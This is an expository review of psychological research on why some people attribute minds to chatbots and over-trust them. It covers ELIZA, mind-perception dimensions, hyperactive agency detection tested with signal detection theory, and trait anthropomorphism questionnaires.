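# Individual differences in attributing minds to chatbots and in over-trusting them

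## What does it mean to attribute a mind to a chatbot, to over-trust it or to depend on it?

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of humanlike qualities, above all mental states, to something that is not human. People do it with pets, cars and storms, and since the 1960s they have done it with conversational computer programs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika, encourage this more than earlier programs did because they produce fluent, relevant text on almost any subject. Some users treat a chatbot as a tool for drafting letters, while others confide in it, follow its advice on serious matters or grieve when a company withdraws it. Psychologists have begun to ask whether lasting traits, such as loneliness or a general readiness to see minds in things, predict these differences. Researchers can study why people attribute minds to chatbots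 without settling the disputed question of whether any chatbot has one.

Marta, an invented user, runs a bakery and talks to a chatbot most evenings. She tells her sister that it understands her. When her sister asks whether it is conscious, Marta says of course not. Last month she followed its advice on an employee's holiday pay without checking, and the advice was wrong. In August she spent two weeks in the mountains with no signal and hardly thought about the chatbot.

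Marta says that the chatbot understands, but she doesn't believe it is conscious. She acts on its advice but can easily do without it. Any one of these could change without the others changing. She might be convinced that it has feelings and still check every figure it gives her. Or she might not believe it has feelings, check everything it tells her, and still be unable to sleep without an hour of its company. Real users show similar mismatches. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use companion and assistant chatbots, includes a 23-year-old man who doubts that his Replika companion is alive but would hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

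### Moving triangles and a typed therapist

Research on such responses predates chatbots. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened. They then asked the women to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost entirely geometrical account, and even she slipped and called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, mostly people but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story, often of two men fighting over a girl.

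Later work, reviewed by Torabian and Grossman (2023) in *When shapes are more than shapes*, has identified some of the cues that make a shape look alive. Shapes tend to look alive when they start, speed up or turn without anything touching them, but usually not when they move steadily or change course only after a collision.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know how the students' responses depended on what was on the screen, not whether the responses were right. The same approach works well for chatbots. But their film is a poor guide to individual differences, since nearly everyone responded alike. They also didn't ask the students whether they believed that the cardboard felt anything, though presumably none did.

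Two decades later, the cue was language. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program that searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. One such rule turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", regardless of what the words after "I am" mean. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient.

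Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, though he gave no numbers. He also raised an early concern about over-trust. He reasoned that if such a simple program can create the illusion that it understands, it can perhaps also create the illusion that its judgment deserves belief, and he warned that "a certain danger lurks there".

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. It is safe to call such attributions mistaken in the case of ELIZA itself. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which estimates the probability that a system is conscious under a range of theoretical stances, starts ELIZA at one in six and ends at 3 per cent or less under every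 stance. Current systems are harder to judge, and Freire and colleagues allow that some psychological attributions to AI may be correct. "Mind attribution" is the more neutral term, since it leaves open whether the user is mistaken.

### Agency and experience

What people attribute, when they attribute a mind, is more than one thing. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys comparing 13 characters, among them a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single question, for instance which of two characters was better able to feel pain, and the set covered 18 mental capacities. The researchers then used factor analysis, a method that looks for items whose scores rise and fall together, and found two groups:

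- **Experience** took in hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
- **Agency** took in self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

God scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents thought characters that seemed to have more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and that it would be more painful to harm characters that seemed to have more experience.

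People tend to attribute more agency than experience to AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 passers-by at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum and asked them about AI in general. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated AI 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience on average. Marta's two statements need not conflict, because she can attribute agency to a chatbot, which includes thinking and recognising emotions, while denying that it has experience, which includes consciousness.

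Researchers now ask people directly what mental capacities they attribute to AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to answer, on a slider from 0 to 100, questions such as "To what extent can generative AI systems experience physical or emotional pain?"

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) notes that other studies have found one dimension or three, rather than two. A more important limitation for studying individual differences is that Gray and colleagues averaged over respondents and analysed how the 13 characters differed from one another. Their result shows how people on average distinguish a frog from a robot, but not whether someone who sees more agency in a robot than most people do also sees more experience in it.

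### Saying it and believing it

Looking back in 1976, Weizenbaum called the reactions to ELIZA "powerful delusional thinking", which is one of many possible readings. The philosopher Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes what people say from the thought behind it. A statement may be direct ("it is conscious") or indirect ("it cares", which ordinarily presupposes feeling), and the same words can come from at least ten different attitudes.

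| Attitude | What lies behind the words | Does the speaker take them to be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic pretence | A company hints at feelings to attract customers and denies them on a help page | No |
| Conformist affirmation | A survey respondent gives the answer that seems expected | No |
| Allegiance affirmation | A forum member shows loyalty to other fans | No |
| Imaginative affirmation | A user plays along, as with a cartoon character | Only within the game |
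| Acceptance | A cautious person decides to act as if the chatbot were conscious, in case it is | No, but plans on it |
| In-between belief | A user sincerely says so, while less conscious reactions point the other way | Partly |
| Unbiased belief | A newcomer infers it from the conversation and would give it up on good evidence | Yes |
| Biased belief | A user finds it comforting and explains contrary evidence away | Yes |
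| Non-bizarre delusion | A user is immovably certain that the chatbot loves them, and a marriage ends over it | Yes |
| Bizarre delusion | A user believes in a godlike AI with a plan of salvation | Yes |

Peters built the list from political psychology, philosophy of mind and the philosophy of psychiatry. Nobody has yet counted how many users belong in each row. The list also has no obvious place for using humanlike terms only as shorthand, which may be the most common case. In *8bit-GPT* (2025), a study in which people talked to a chatbot on old Macintosh systems, one participant was willing to use such terms "for the sake of linguistic simplicity" but considered the chatbot "fundamentally just math".

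Still, the distinction matters for research. A survey records what people say, so the share of respondents who ascribe consciousness to ChatGPT may mix several of these attitudes. Self-reports can also miss attitudes that people would disown. For example, someone may sincerely deny that a chatbot is conscious yet feel guilty after insulting it.

Peters starts from the view, common among experts, that current chatbots show little or no evidence of consciousness. Much of the taxonomy would still apply if the experts were wrong, because biased and unbiased beliefs differ in how the believer handles evidence. The two delusion categories depend more on the experts being right, because the psychiatric definition that Peters borrows requires a false belief, held against overwhelming counterevidence, that impairs the person's life.

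Attributing a mind to a chatbot might benefit the user even if the attribution is false or unfounded. As evidence of practical benefits, Peters cites a study of Replika users by Guingrich and Graziano, in which people who rated the bot as more conscious also saw it more positively. This is weak support because contented users may rate the bot generously on both measures, and Peters also cites users who lost interest in human company.

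Peters's more ambitious claim is that some users' belief in a chatbot's mind is "epistemically innocent". The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti uses this term for an irrational belief that significantly helps the holder to gain or keep knowledge, when no less irrational belief is available that would help as much. A person who knows little about computing may be unable to make sense of a conversation partner without a mind, and believing in one gives them an explanation that keeps them curious and willing to explore. A bereaved or isolated person may hold on to memories and a sense of self by repeatedly telling their story to a chatbot they believe has a mind. The term does not cover developers who know how the chatbot works, or users who could easily accept that it has no mind but find that less fun.

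I̶t is fair to doubt how often the conditions hold.

Peters takes the benefits from research on delusions in general and offers no measurements of memory or curiosity in chatbot users. Users might also benefit as much from imagining a listener as from believing in one, in which case the second condition fails. Peters adds that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits. Still, an unfounded attribution is not a harm in itself, so anyone who wants to correct it needs a further reason.

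### Trust, reliance, attachment and dependence

Marta's mistake over the holiday pay had no obvious connection to consciousness, and the terms for it come from a different literature. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, complains that researchers often treat these terms as points on a single scale.

Trust is an expectation that a system is competent, reliable or well-meaning. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or delegating a task or a judgment to it. The two often go together, but a student with a deadline may hand in a chatbot's answer while suspecting that it is wrong. Over-trust is trusting a system more than its reliability on the matter at hand warrants.

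Whether someone over-trusts a chatbot depends on the task. Suppose that a chatbot converts recipe quantities correctly 98 times in 100 and answers questions about local employment law correctly 60 times in 100. If Marta expects it to be right 90 times in 100 on both, she slightly under-trusts it on recipes and badly over-trusts it on the law. We can establish this by comparing her expectation with the chatbot's record on each task. This doesn't require a theory of consciousness, because a conscious friend can be very unreliable on employment law, while a pocket calculator deserves nearly complete trust in arithmetic.

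Believing that a chatbot has a mind might still lead to over-trust, for instance if a user reasons that a chatbot that cares about her would not mislead her. This causal claim needs its own evidence, and so far there is little. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, cites one study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted shifts in users' beliefs better than seeing it as conscious did.

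Emotional attachment means feeling close to a chatbot, which can include taking comfort in it, confiding in it and missing it. It may be harmless or helpful. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot to manage one's feelings, with impaired control over use or harm to the rest of one's life. Yan rightly insists on impaired control or harm, because otherwise every devoted user would count as ill. If Marta talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening, she has a habit, which becomes dependence if she keeps trying to stop and cannot, or if she starts missing work or dropping friends. Many published scales don't clearly separate attachment from dependence, and a high score on a "dependence" questionnaire may reflect closeness or heavy use for work.

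### Traits, passing states and the size of a correlation

A trait is a lasting tendency that appears across occasions and objects, whereas a state is how someone responds to one thing on one day. Trait anthropomorphism, for example, is a person's general tendency to see humanlike qualities in cars, animals and machines. Another trait is attachment anxiety, the tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance in close relationships.

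Banks and Li point out that the same person may perceive a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. Users in *Digital Companionship* felt that their conversations were real in the moment, but judged on reflection that they could not be. A single questionnaire filled in just after a moving conversation therefore measures both the person's general tendency to perceive a mind and their state at that moment. Separating the two requires repeated measurement or questions about many different objects.

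Most evidence on traits comes as a correlation (*r*), which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line pattern. It ranges from −1 (a perfect straight line, with one score falling as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line pattern) to 1 (a perfect straight line, with both rising together). Squaring *r* gives the variance explained, the share of the spread in one set of scores that goes along with the other.

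Banks and Li found that, across participants, ratings of AI's agency and of its experience correlated at *r* = 0.475. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.23, so about 23 per cent of the variation in experience ratings is shared with agency ratings. Predicting a participant's experience score from their agency score gives a typical error only about 12 per cent smaller than guessing the average for everybody. At *r* = 0.3, the shared variation is 9 per cent and the error shrinks by about 5 per cent.

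The analysis included only about 38 people, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.7. Much larger correlations also appear in this literature, but they often don't measure differences between respondents. Gray and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a character's agency and how much it seemed to deserve punishment, which accounts for 67 per cent of the variance. They compared the average scores of 13 characters, and averaging removes the disagreement between respondents that a study of traits is meant to explain.

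A correlation also doesn't show what caused what. If lonelier people use companion chatbots more, loneliness may have led them to the chatbots, heavy use may have made them lonelier, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have caused both.

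## Do some people detect agents that are not there more readily than others?

Some people might see minds in chatbots because they are quick to detect agents in general. They might see a face in tree bark, or think a creaking stair is a burglar. Psychologists call this agency detection, which means judging that something present, or the cause of an event, is an agent with goals. Much of the research on it comes from the study of religion, where scholars hoped it would help explain belief in gods and ghosts.

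### The argument from predators

Suppose rustling grass hides a leopard one time in 20. An early human loses 1 unit of energy by fleeing and 100 by staying put when there is a leopard. Over 20 rustles, someone who always flees loses 20 units and someone who never flees loses 100. Fleeing every time is therefore better, even though 19 of the 20 flights are needless.

McKay and Whitehouse (2015), in *Religion and Morality*, credit the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie with the argument that if missing an agent regularly harmed our ancestors more than imagining one, natural selection should have left us with a bias towards imagining them. Guthrie was thinking mainly of other humans, but in 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea to agents of every kind. He proposed a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), a mental mechanism that evolution has biased towards detecting agents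 that are not there. McKay and Whitehouse distinguish a narrow version, in which people perceive agents in ambiguous scenes, from a broader one, in which they also attribute patterns and unexplained events to agents.

Mistakenly sensing an agent is different from believing in a god. Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2018), in *Seeking the supernatural*, describe how Barrett and Jonathan Lanman tried to connect the two in 2008. On their account, a person first senses a presence and then uses the ordinary ability to reason about minds to give it beliefs and desires. They did not think that false alarms were enough to produce religion. Seeing a curtain move by itself makes a ghost story more believable, and having heard the story makes a person more alert to moving curtains.

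If this account is right, people should tend to detect an agent when a scene is ambiguous, especially if it is also threatening. People who do this more than others should also be more likely to believe in spirits or gods. This second prediction needs an extra assumption, because the leopard argument explains why everybody would have the bias but not why it would be stronger in some people.

### Separating poor eyesight from a readiness to say yes

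A common test uses a film of a person walking in the dark with lights on their joints. The screen shows only 12 moving white dots, which most people recognise at once as a walker. The experimenter adds other moving dots to every display as visual noise, and in half of the displays also scrambles the positions of the original 12 so that no walker is present. The participant says whether there is a walker. A correct yes is a hit, and a mistaken yes is a false alarm.

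Signal detection theory turns these two rates into two separate measures. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well the person can tell walkers from scrambled dots. Response bias (*c*) is the person's general leaning towards "yes" or "no":

*d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms)

*c* = −½ (*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms))

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A negative *c* means the observer leans towards "yes", and a positive *c* means the observer leans towards "no". Four invented observers, who each see 100 displays with a walker and 100 without, show why both measures are necessary.

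| Observer | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 84 | 16 | 1.99 | 0 |
| Bram | 93 | 31 | 1.97 | −0.49 |
| Chloe | 69 | 7 | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Dov | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0 |

For Bram, *z*(0.93) is 1.476 and *z*(0.31) is −0.496. Their difference gives a *d′* of 1.97, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a *c* of −0.49. Bram and Dov both report 31 walkers that aren't there, Bram because he says yes more readily than Ada, though he sees as well as she does, and Dov because he sees less well, though he has no bias.

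HADD theory is a claim about people like Bram, so counting false alarms is not enough to test it. Even an unbiased observer makes more false alarms as the picture gets worse. With *c* fixed at 0, they rise from 16 in 100 when *d′* is 2 to 50 in 100 when *d′* is 0.

The theory also gives the value of *c* that would keep the total cost of errors as low as possible:

*c* = (1/*d′*) × ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

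where *p* is the probability that an agent is present. If agents are present half the time and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best *c* is −1.15 when *d′* is 2 and −2.30 when *d′* is 1. The less the observer can see, the more the costs should weigh. A mind built to avoid leopards should therefore have a negative *c*, and *c* should fall further as the scene gets murkier.

### Believers and sceptics

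The early findings fit the theory. In 2013 the psychologist Michiel van Elk reported that believers in the paranormal were more prone than sceptics to see walkers that weren't there, and Riekki and colleagues reported that paranormal and religious believers were more prone to see illusory faces. Van Elk's effect was fairly large, at *d* = 0.77 according to *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019). Here *d*, a different measure from *d′*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

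A detection task asks a yes-or-no question, so someone who tends to say yes to anything would seem to over-detect agents even without a specific bias toward seeing them. Van Elk (2015), in *Perceptual Biases in Relation to Paranormal and Conspiracy Beliefs*, avoided this problem by making people choose between an agent and a thing. At two paranormal fairs in Dutch sports halls, 55 visitors looked at 240 pictures of faces and houses, under four levels of visual noise, and pressed a button to classify each as a face or a house. If believers in the paranormal over-detect agents, they should mistake houses for faces.

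The 29 stronger believers showed no bias towards seeing faces, as they were about as accurate with faces as with houses at every level of noise. The 26 sceptics, however, mistook faces for houses more often as the noise increased. Van Elk suggested that the earlier findings might reflect a general tendency among believers to say yes.

This counts against HADD, since the believers had no bias towards agents. It counts less clearly against individual differences, because the two groups did differ in how readily they saw a face. However, the sample was small, and the difference between the groups was clear only at the heaviest noise. The sceptics were also visitors to a paranormal fair, so they may not have been very sceptical.

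If belief and detection reinforce each other, thinking about a spirit should make people readier to see an agent. Van Elk, Rutjens and colleagues tested this in five experiments in *Priming of supernatural agent concepts and agency detection* (2016). Before each intact or scrambled display of a walker or a face, participants saw a word for a supernatural agent, a human or an animal. Words for humans made it easier to detect agents. Words for supernatural agents had no general effect, although in three of the experiments they affected religious and non-religious participants differently.

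Experiments in the opposite direction, testing whether agency cues such as a pair of eyes make people more religious, have also failed to show the effect. Van Leeuwen and van Elk describe four studies by Jonathan Jong, who showed people pictures of eyes or had them look for faces in objects, and found no effect on how religious they said they were. In a similar study by Bastiaan Rutjens, people who saw agency cues tended, if anything, to say they were less religious. Van Leeuwen and van Elk suspect that many more null results have gone unpublished.

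Later correlational studies also provide little evidence that believers detect absent agents more readily. Maij and colleagues pooled 130 people from four experiments and found that neither religiosity nor paranormal belief was significantly related to response bias. However, average paranormal belief in the separate experiments was between 2.0 and 2.7 on a seven-point scale, and a relation is hard to find when few participants believe strongly. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, also found no relation, and they cite several other studies with mixed or null results, including a virtual-reality study by Tratner and colleagues (2020).

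Where a correlation does appear, belief may have caused the bias, since people who read auras or tea leaves get a lot of practice in finding patterns. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* (van Elk, 2022) reports an association between supernatural belief and illusory agency detection in several of van Elk's own studies, but concludes that upbringing matters far more. In one cross-cultural study, the best predictor of belief was whether people's parents had visibly practised their religion, for instance by attending services.

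### Do fear and noise make people see agents?

Maij and colleagues tested the other prediction directly in six experiments with 233 participants. They tried to frighten people with pictures of snakes and guns, dissonant music like that used in horror films, and a virtual walk through a dark basement. Meanwhile, the participants looked for walking figures among dots, listened for voices in white noise, or judged whether geometric shapes were moving intentionally.

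None of the threats made participants more inclined to report an agent. In the five experiments with walkers or voices, participants were biased towards answering that nobody was there. Louder white noise strengthened this bias, which is the opposite of what a hyperactive agency detection device should do.

The moving shapes were the exception. Participants saw intention in 96 per cent of the films designed to show it, 55 per cent of those with random movement and 10 per cent of those with mechanical movement. The overall leaning towards "yes" was slight, but it fits a suggestion by the religion scholar Anders Lisdorf that people over-detect intentions more than they over-detect agents. *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, which is favourable to HADD, cites Heider and Simmel's film as strong evidence for it. But that film also concerns intention, since the triangles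 are in plain view and viewers do not have to detect them.

False alarms were common, occurring in 26 per cent of the displays and recordings that contained no agent. Defenders of HADD cite this as one of several replies, but it doesn't show a bias, as Dov's case makes clear.

A better reply is that the participants were not very frightened. In one of the picture experiments, images of snakes and guns made people no more anxious than the control images, which included dirty toilets and cockroaches. The virtual basement raised average anxiety from 1.80 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, but that is not strong fear. Maij and colleagues concede that stronger fear might have an effect, but point out that a hypersensitive device should react even to mild fear.

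Defenders can also object that mistakes have no consequences in a laboratory. By the formula above, an observer who expects agents half the time and considers both errors equally bad should have a *c* of 0. But HADD is supposed to be built in, so it should operate whatever the stakes. McKay made this point to Maij and colleagues, arguing that if the experimenter penalized misses, any sensible person would start saying yes, and the result would not be evidence of an evolved bias.

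Finally, the threat had little to do with the task, since a dark basement is not a place where people would normally listen for voices in white noise. Van Leeuwen and van Elk report an experiment in which the threat and the task were more closely connected. People walked through virtual forests and pressed a button whenever they felt that another person or an animal was present. They pressed it more in a dark, threatening forest than in a bright one, and the difference was larger when the forest included sounds such as a breaking branch. This is the best evidence here for the HADD prediction. But a dark forest is harder to see in as well as more frightening, and most people have learned from films to expect someone or something there.

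Van Leeuwen and van Elk also doubt that there is a single device. Different brain areas respond to faces, bodies, voices and biological movement, and some have other functions too. For example, one area that responds to faces also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in bird experts. *Linking Agent Detection of Invisible Presences to the Self* attributes the feeling that somebody is standing nearby to a failure to keep track of signals from one's own body. If there are many mechanisms, a person who often sees faces in clouds may not often hear voices in the wind, and a single score for "agency detection" might not mean much.

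### Expecting company

In 2019 the religion researcher Marc Andersen proposed an alternative based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It corrects them more when the incoming signal seems reliable, so people rely more on expectation in fog than in good light. On this view, people see agents that aren't there when they expect agents and can't see well, not because they have a standing bias towards agents.

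In the formula for *c*, HADD theory relies on the relative harm of the two errors, while Andersen's model relies on *p*, the probability of an agent. Suppose both errors are equally harmful. An observer who expects a walker in 75 per cent of displays should have a *c* of −0.55 when *d′* is 2 and −1.10 when *d′* is 1. For an observer who expects one in 25 per cent, the values are +0.55 and +1.10. So the gap between the two observers should widen as the display becomes less clear.

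Szymanek and colleagues tested this with 74 Polish speakers aged 18 to 40. Each watched 160 two-second displays, with 24, 48, 96 or 192 noise dots. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that any display had a 75 per cent chance of containing a walker, and told the other group 25 per cent. The true figure was 50 per cent for both groups.

Participants who expected more walkers said yes more often. From the lightest noise to the heaviest, the effect sizes (*d*) for the difference in *c* between the groups were 0.79, 0.83, 1.38 and 1.55. At the heaviest noise, *c* differed by 0.53. For someone with a *d′* of 1, raising *c* from 0 to 0.53 would cut false alarms from 31 in 100 to 15. The widening of the gap was statistically significant only at the heaviest noise.

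Supernatural belief didn't predict response bias. Scores on a questionnaire about the paranormal explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in response bias. A more complicated exploratory analysis suggested that belief might interact with noise and expectation, but the researchers found nothing significant when they analysed the two noisiest conditions separately.

As the number of dots rose, participants in every group became more likely to miss a walker than to imagine one. Szymanek and colleagues take this as strong evidence against HADD, and it is hard to see how a mechanism for avoiding missed agents could produce it. The result also fits poorly with a simple version of Andersen's model. Under that model, people who expected walkers in 75 per cent of displays should have shifted towards "yes" as the noise increased, but they shifted towards "no". Perhaps participants assumed that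 a display they couldn't make out contained no walker.

Expectation may have changed only what participants answered, not what they saw. Someone who can't see anything may reason that a walker is probably there because the experimenter said so. Szymanek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a group that knows the true figure. However, 26 participants guessed the purpose of the study before they were halfway through, and the instruction had almost no effect on them. If people had merely been trying to please the experimenters, the effect should have been largest among those who knew what the experimenters wanted.

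Expectation can also make people sense someone who is not there. Van Leeuwen and van Elk describe studies in which participants wore blindfolds, heard white noise, and put on a "God helmet" that they believed could stimulate the brain and cause mystical experiences. The helmet was never on, but many of those who thought it was reported intense experiences, often of someone else being there.

Andersen's model may also explain why believers in ghosts often perform like everyone else in the laboratory. They may expect a ghost in a ruined abbey, but they have no special reason to expect a walking figure on a computer screen. Van Leeuwen and van Elk add that people mostly learn from their culture that spirits exist, and that believers then seek out settings where they hope to meet one, by going to dim churches, praying before statues or holding rituals. If so, differences in how often people sense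 an agent may depend more on what they believe and where they go than on a general perceptual trait.

### Stable differences

None of this rules out lasting differences between people, but most of the studies above did not test the same people twice.

In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) showed 312 people animations of two dots, one of which was programmed to pursue the other more or less directly. At the most direct setting, it headed straight for its target, and each lower setting let it stray from that path by a wider angle. Participants rated each animation on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing". The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings to show how direct the pursuit had to be before that person saw a chase.

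About 71 days later, 240 of them rated new animations. Each person's earlier curve predicted their new ratings better than the average of everyone else's curves did, and the main features of the curves had moderate to good reliability. So people seem to differ in how much evidence they need before they see a chase, and these differences seem to last for months.

These differences were only weakly linked to personality. In a separate group of 279 people, Varrier and colleagues tried to predict readiness to see a chase from 14 traits. Together, the traits predicted the ratings better than chance. More extraverted people, less agreeable people and those who reported fewer difficulties with communication were somewhat readier to see a chase. Loneliness did not stand out as a predictor.

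There are two reasons for caution in applying this to agency detection. First, the researchers had told all participants that the dots traced the movements of children in a park, so participants knew they were watching agents and judged only whether the agents were interacting. Second, people use rating scales differently. Those who used more of the scale for chasing also used more of it in a second task, about playing and fighting (*r* = 0.44), which may reflect confidence or a preference for extreme answers as much as perception. A stable habit of answering would also produce a stable curve.

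Paranoia may be a more promising trait. In *Paranoid and teleological thinking give rise to distinct social hallucinations in vision*, Castiello and colleagues (2024) also used displays in which one disc may or may not be chasing another. People who scored higher on paranoia more often reported a chase when there was none, and so did people with a stronger tendency to see purpose in events. The experimenters knew which displays contained a chase, so these answers could be wrong, unlike the ratings in Varrier and colleagues' study.

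Maij and colleagues similarly found in their pooled sample that people who saw the world as dangerous, agreeing with statements such as "I often fear for my own safety", were slightly more inclined to report agents or intentions. Of the five questionnaires, only this one was significantly related to response bias, and the analysis was exploratory, so the result could easily be a fluke. A questionnaire on trait anthropomorphism just missed significance (*p* = 0.061, meaning that a relation at least this strong would turn up about 6 per cent of the time if there were none) and explained less than 1 per cent of the variance. Seeing walkers in noise is therefore at most loosely connected to attributing consciousness to the ocean, the subject of one item in that questionnaire.

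### From moving dots to fluent text

A chatbot's reply is clearly legible, unlike a walker among 192 stray dots, and the user knows that something produced it. The uncertainty is about what kind of thing that is, which looking harder at the screen won't resolve. Even if some people have a low threshold for seeing figures in noise, that need not make them readier to attribute a mind to a chatbot.

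Researchers also can't score the answers in the same way. To calculate *d′* and *c*, the experimenter must know which displays contain a walker. There is no agreement on which chatbots, if any, have minds, so researchers can't score a user's statement that "it understands me" as a hit or a false alarm.

A detection task also doesn't measure belief. Van Leeuwen and van Elk note that you may recoil if somebody throws a rubber snake at you, even though you know it is rubber. A user may likewise feel that a chatbot is someone without believing it.

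Some of these findings may apply to chatbots better than HADD does. If expectation shapes what people detect, then what a company, a friend or a news story has told a user about chatbots could matter more than any perceptual trait. The slight tendency to see intention in moving shapes is more relevant to chatbots than the detection of walkers, because people watching the shapes, like people using a chatbot, can see the object clearly and have to interpret what it does. A habit of saying yes could also affect answers to a questionnaire about chatbots, as it may have affected the early studies of believers, because someone who agrees with most statements is likely to agree that ChatGPT has feelings.

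Signal detection applies to conversation when people judge whether the other party is a person or a program, because that question has a known answer. Maij and colleagues cite an experiment by Carey Morewedge in which participants played a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. Participants were more likely to think their partner was a human rather than a computer when the outcome was bad for them than when it was good.

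The studies of walkers, faces and chases described here did not include questions about chatbots. In a direct test, the same people would complete a detection task, answer questions about a chatbot's mind, and answer some unrelated yes-or-no questions to measure how freely they say yes. If results on the detection task still predicted the answers about the chatbot after adjusting for yes-saying, that would be some evidence that a perceptual trait was involved.

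## Is the tendency to anthropomorphize a stable trait that questionnaires can measure?

Researchers can ask people how much of a mind various things have, rather than test how they see moving dots. If someone gives high ratings to cows, trees and computers, and does so again months later, that suggests a lasting, general tendency to anthropomorphize, called trait anthropomorphism.

The best-known measure of the tendency to anthropomorphize is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) introduced in *Who Sees Human?*. People answer its 15 scored questions on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). One question is "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" Others are about the extent to which a cheetah feels emotions or an ordinary computer has a mind of its own.

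The questions ask about the same five mental capacities in animals, nature and machines. Marta, the baker who talks to a chatbot most evenings, might answer as follows.

| | Mind of its own | Free will | Intentions | Consciousness | Emotions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Insect: 3 | Fish: 4 | Cows: 7 | Reptile: 5 | Cheetah: 9 | 28 |
| Nature | Tree: 2 | Mountain: 0 | Wind: 0 | Ocean: 0 | Environment: 1 | 3 |
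| Machines | Computer: 3 | Car: 0 | Technology: 1 | Robot: 1 | Television: 0 | 5 |

Marta's ratings add up to 36 out of 150. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, gave the IDAQ to British adults chosen to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Their scores averaged 46 and ranged from 6 to 102. Marta is therefore a little below average, and most of her points come from the questions about animals.

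Another 15 questions, about how durable, useful, good-looking, active or lethargic things are, serve as controls. Someone who gives high ratings to everything will score high on both sets, so the controls help to detect the kind of yes-saying that may have affected the early studies of paranormal believers. In *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, younger adults averaged 53 on the scored questions and older adults 40, but the two groups averaged 88 and 87 on the controls, so the younger adults were not just giving higher ratings in general.

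Waytz and colleagues described differences in people's tendency to anthropomorphize as stable. They also reported that scores on the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) predicted how much moral concern people showed for an agent, how much responsibility and trust they placed in it, and how much it influenced them socially.

### Why some people might anthropomorphize more

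In *On Seeing Human* (2007), the same three psychologists, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, had already proposed that anthropomorphizing depends on what people know, how much they want to understand and predict things, and how much they lack human company.

People know a great deal about being human, and they use this knowledge to explain other things when it comes to mind easily and seems to apply. When a van won't start, a mechanic may think of the starter motor, while an owner who knows nothing about engines may think the van is being stubborn. Lasting differences in knowledge should therefore produce lasting differences in anthropomorphism. But these differences may be limited to particular kinds of things, since a mechanic who doesn't anthropomorphize vans may still anthropomorphize plants.

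Attributing goals to something can make its behaviour easier to predict. People who strongly dislike uncertainty should therefore anthropomorphize more than others, especially when an object behaves unpredictably. Hortensius and colleagues describe experiments by Waytz, Morewedge and others in which people attributed more mental states to unpredictable gadgets than to predictable ones.

A later experiment did not find that unpredictability makes a robot seem more human. In *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019) had 53 people move their heads in time with a small robot called QBo in one session and out of time with it in another. If unpredictability had this effect, people should have attributed more of a mind to QBo when it was out of step. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the sessions, though Heijnen and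 colleagues acknowledge that their design may have been at fault.

People who lack company may look for it in pets, objects or machines. If so, chronically lonely people should anthropomorphize more than others. Researchers have since tried to replicate evidence for this, with mixed results.

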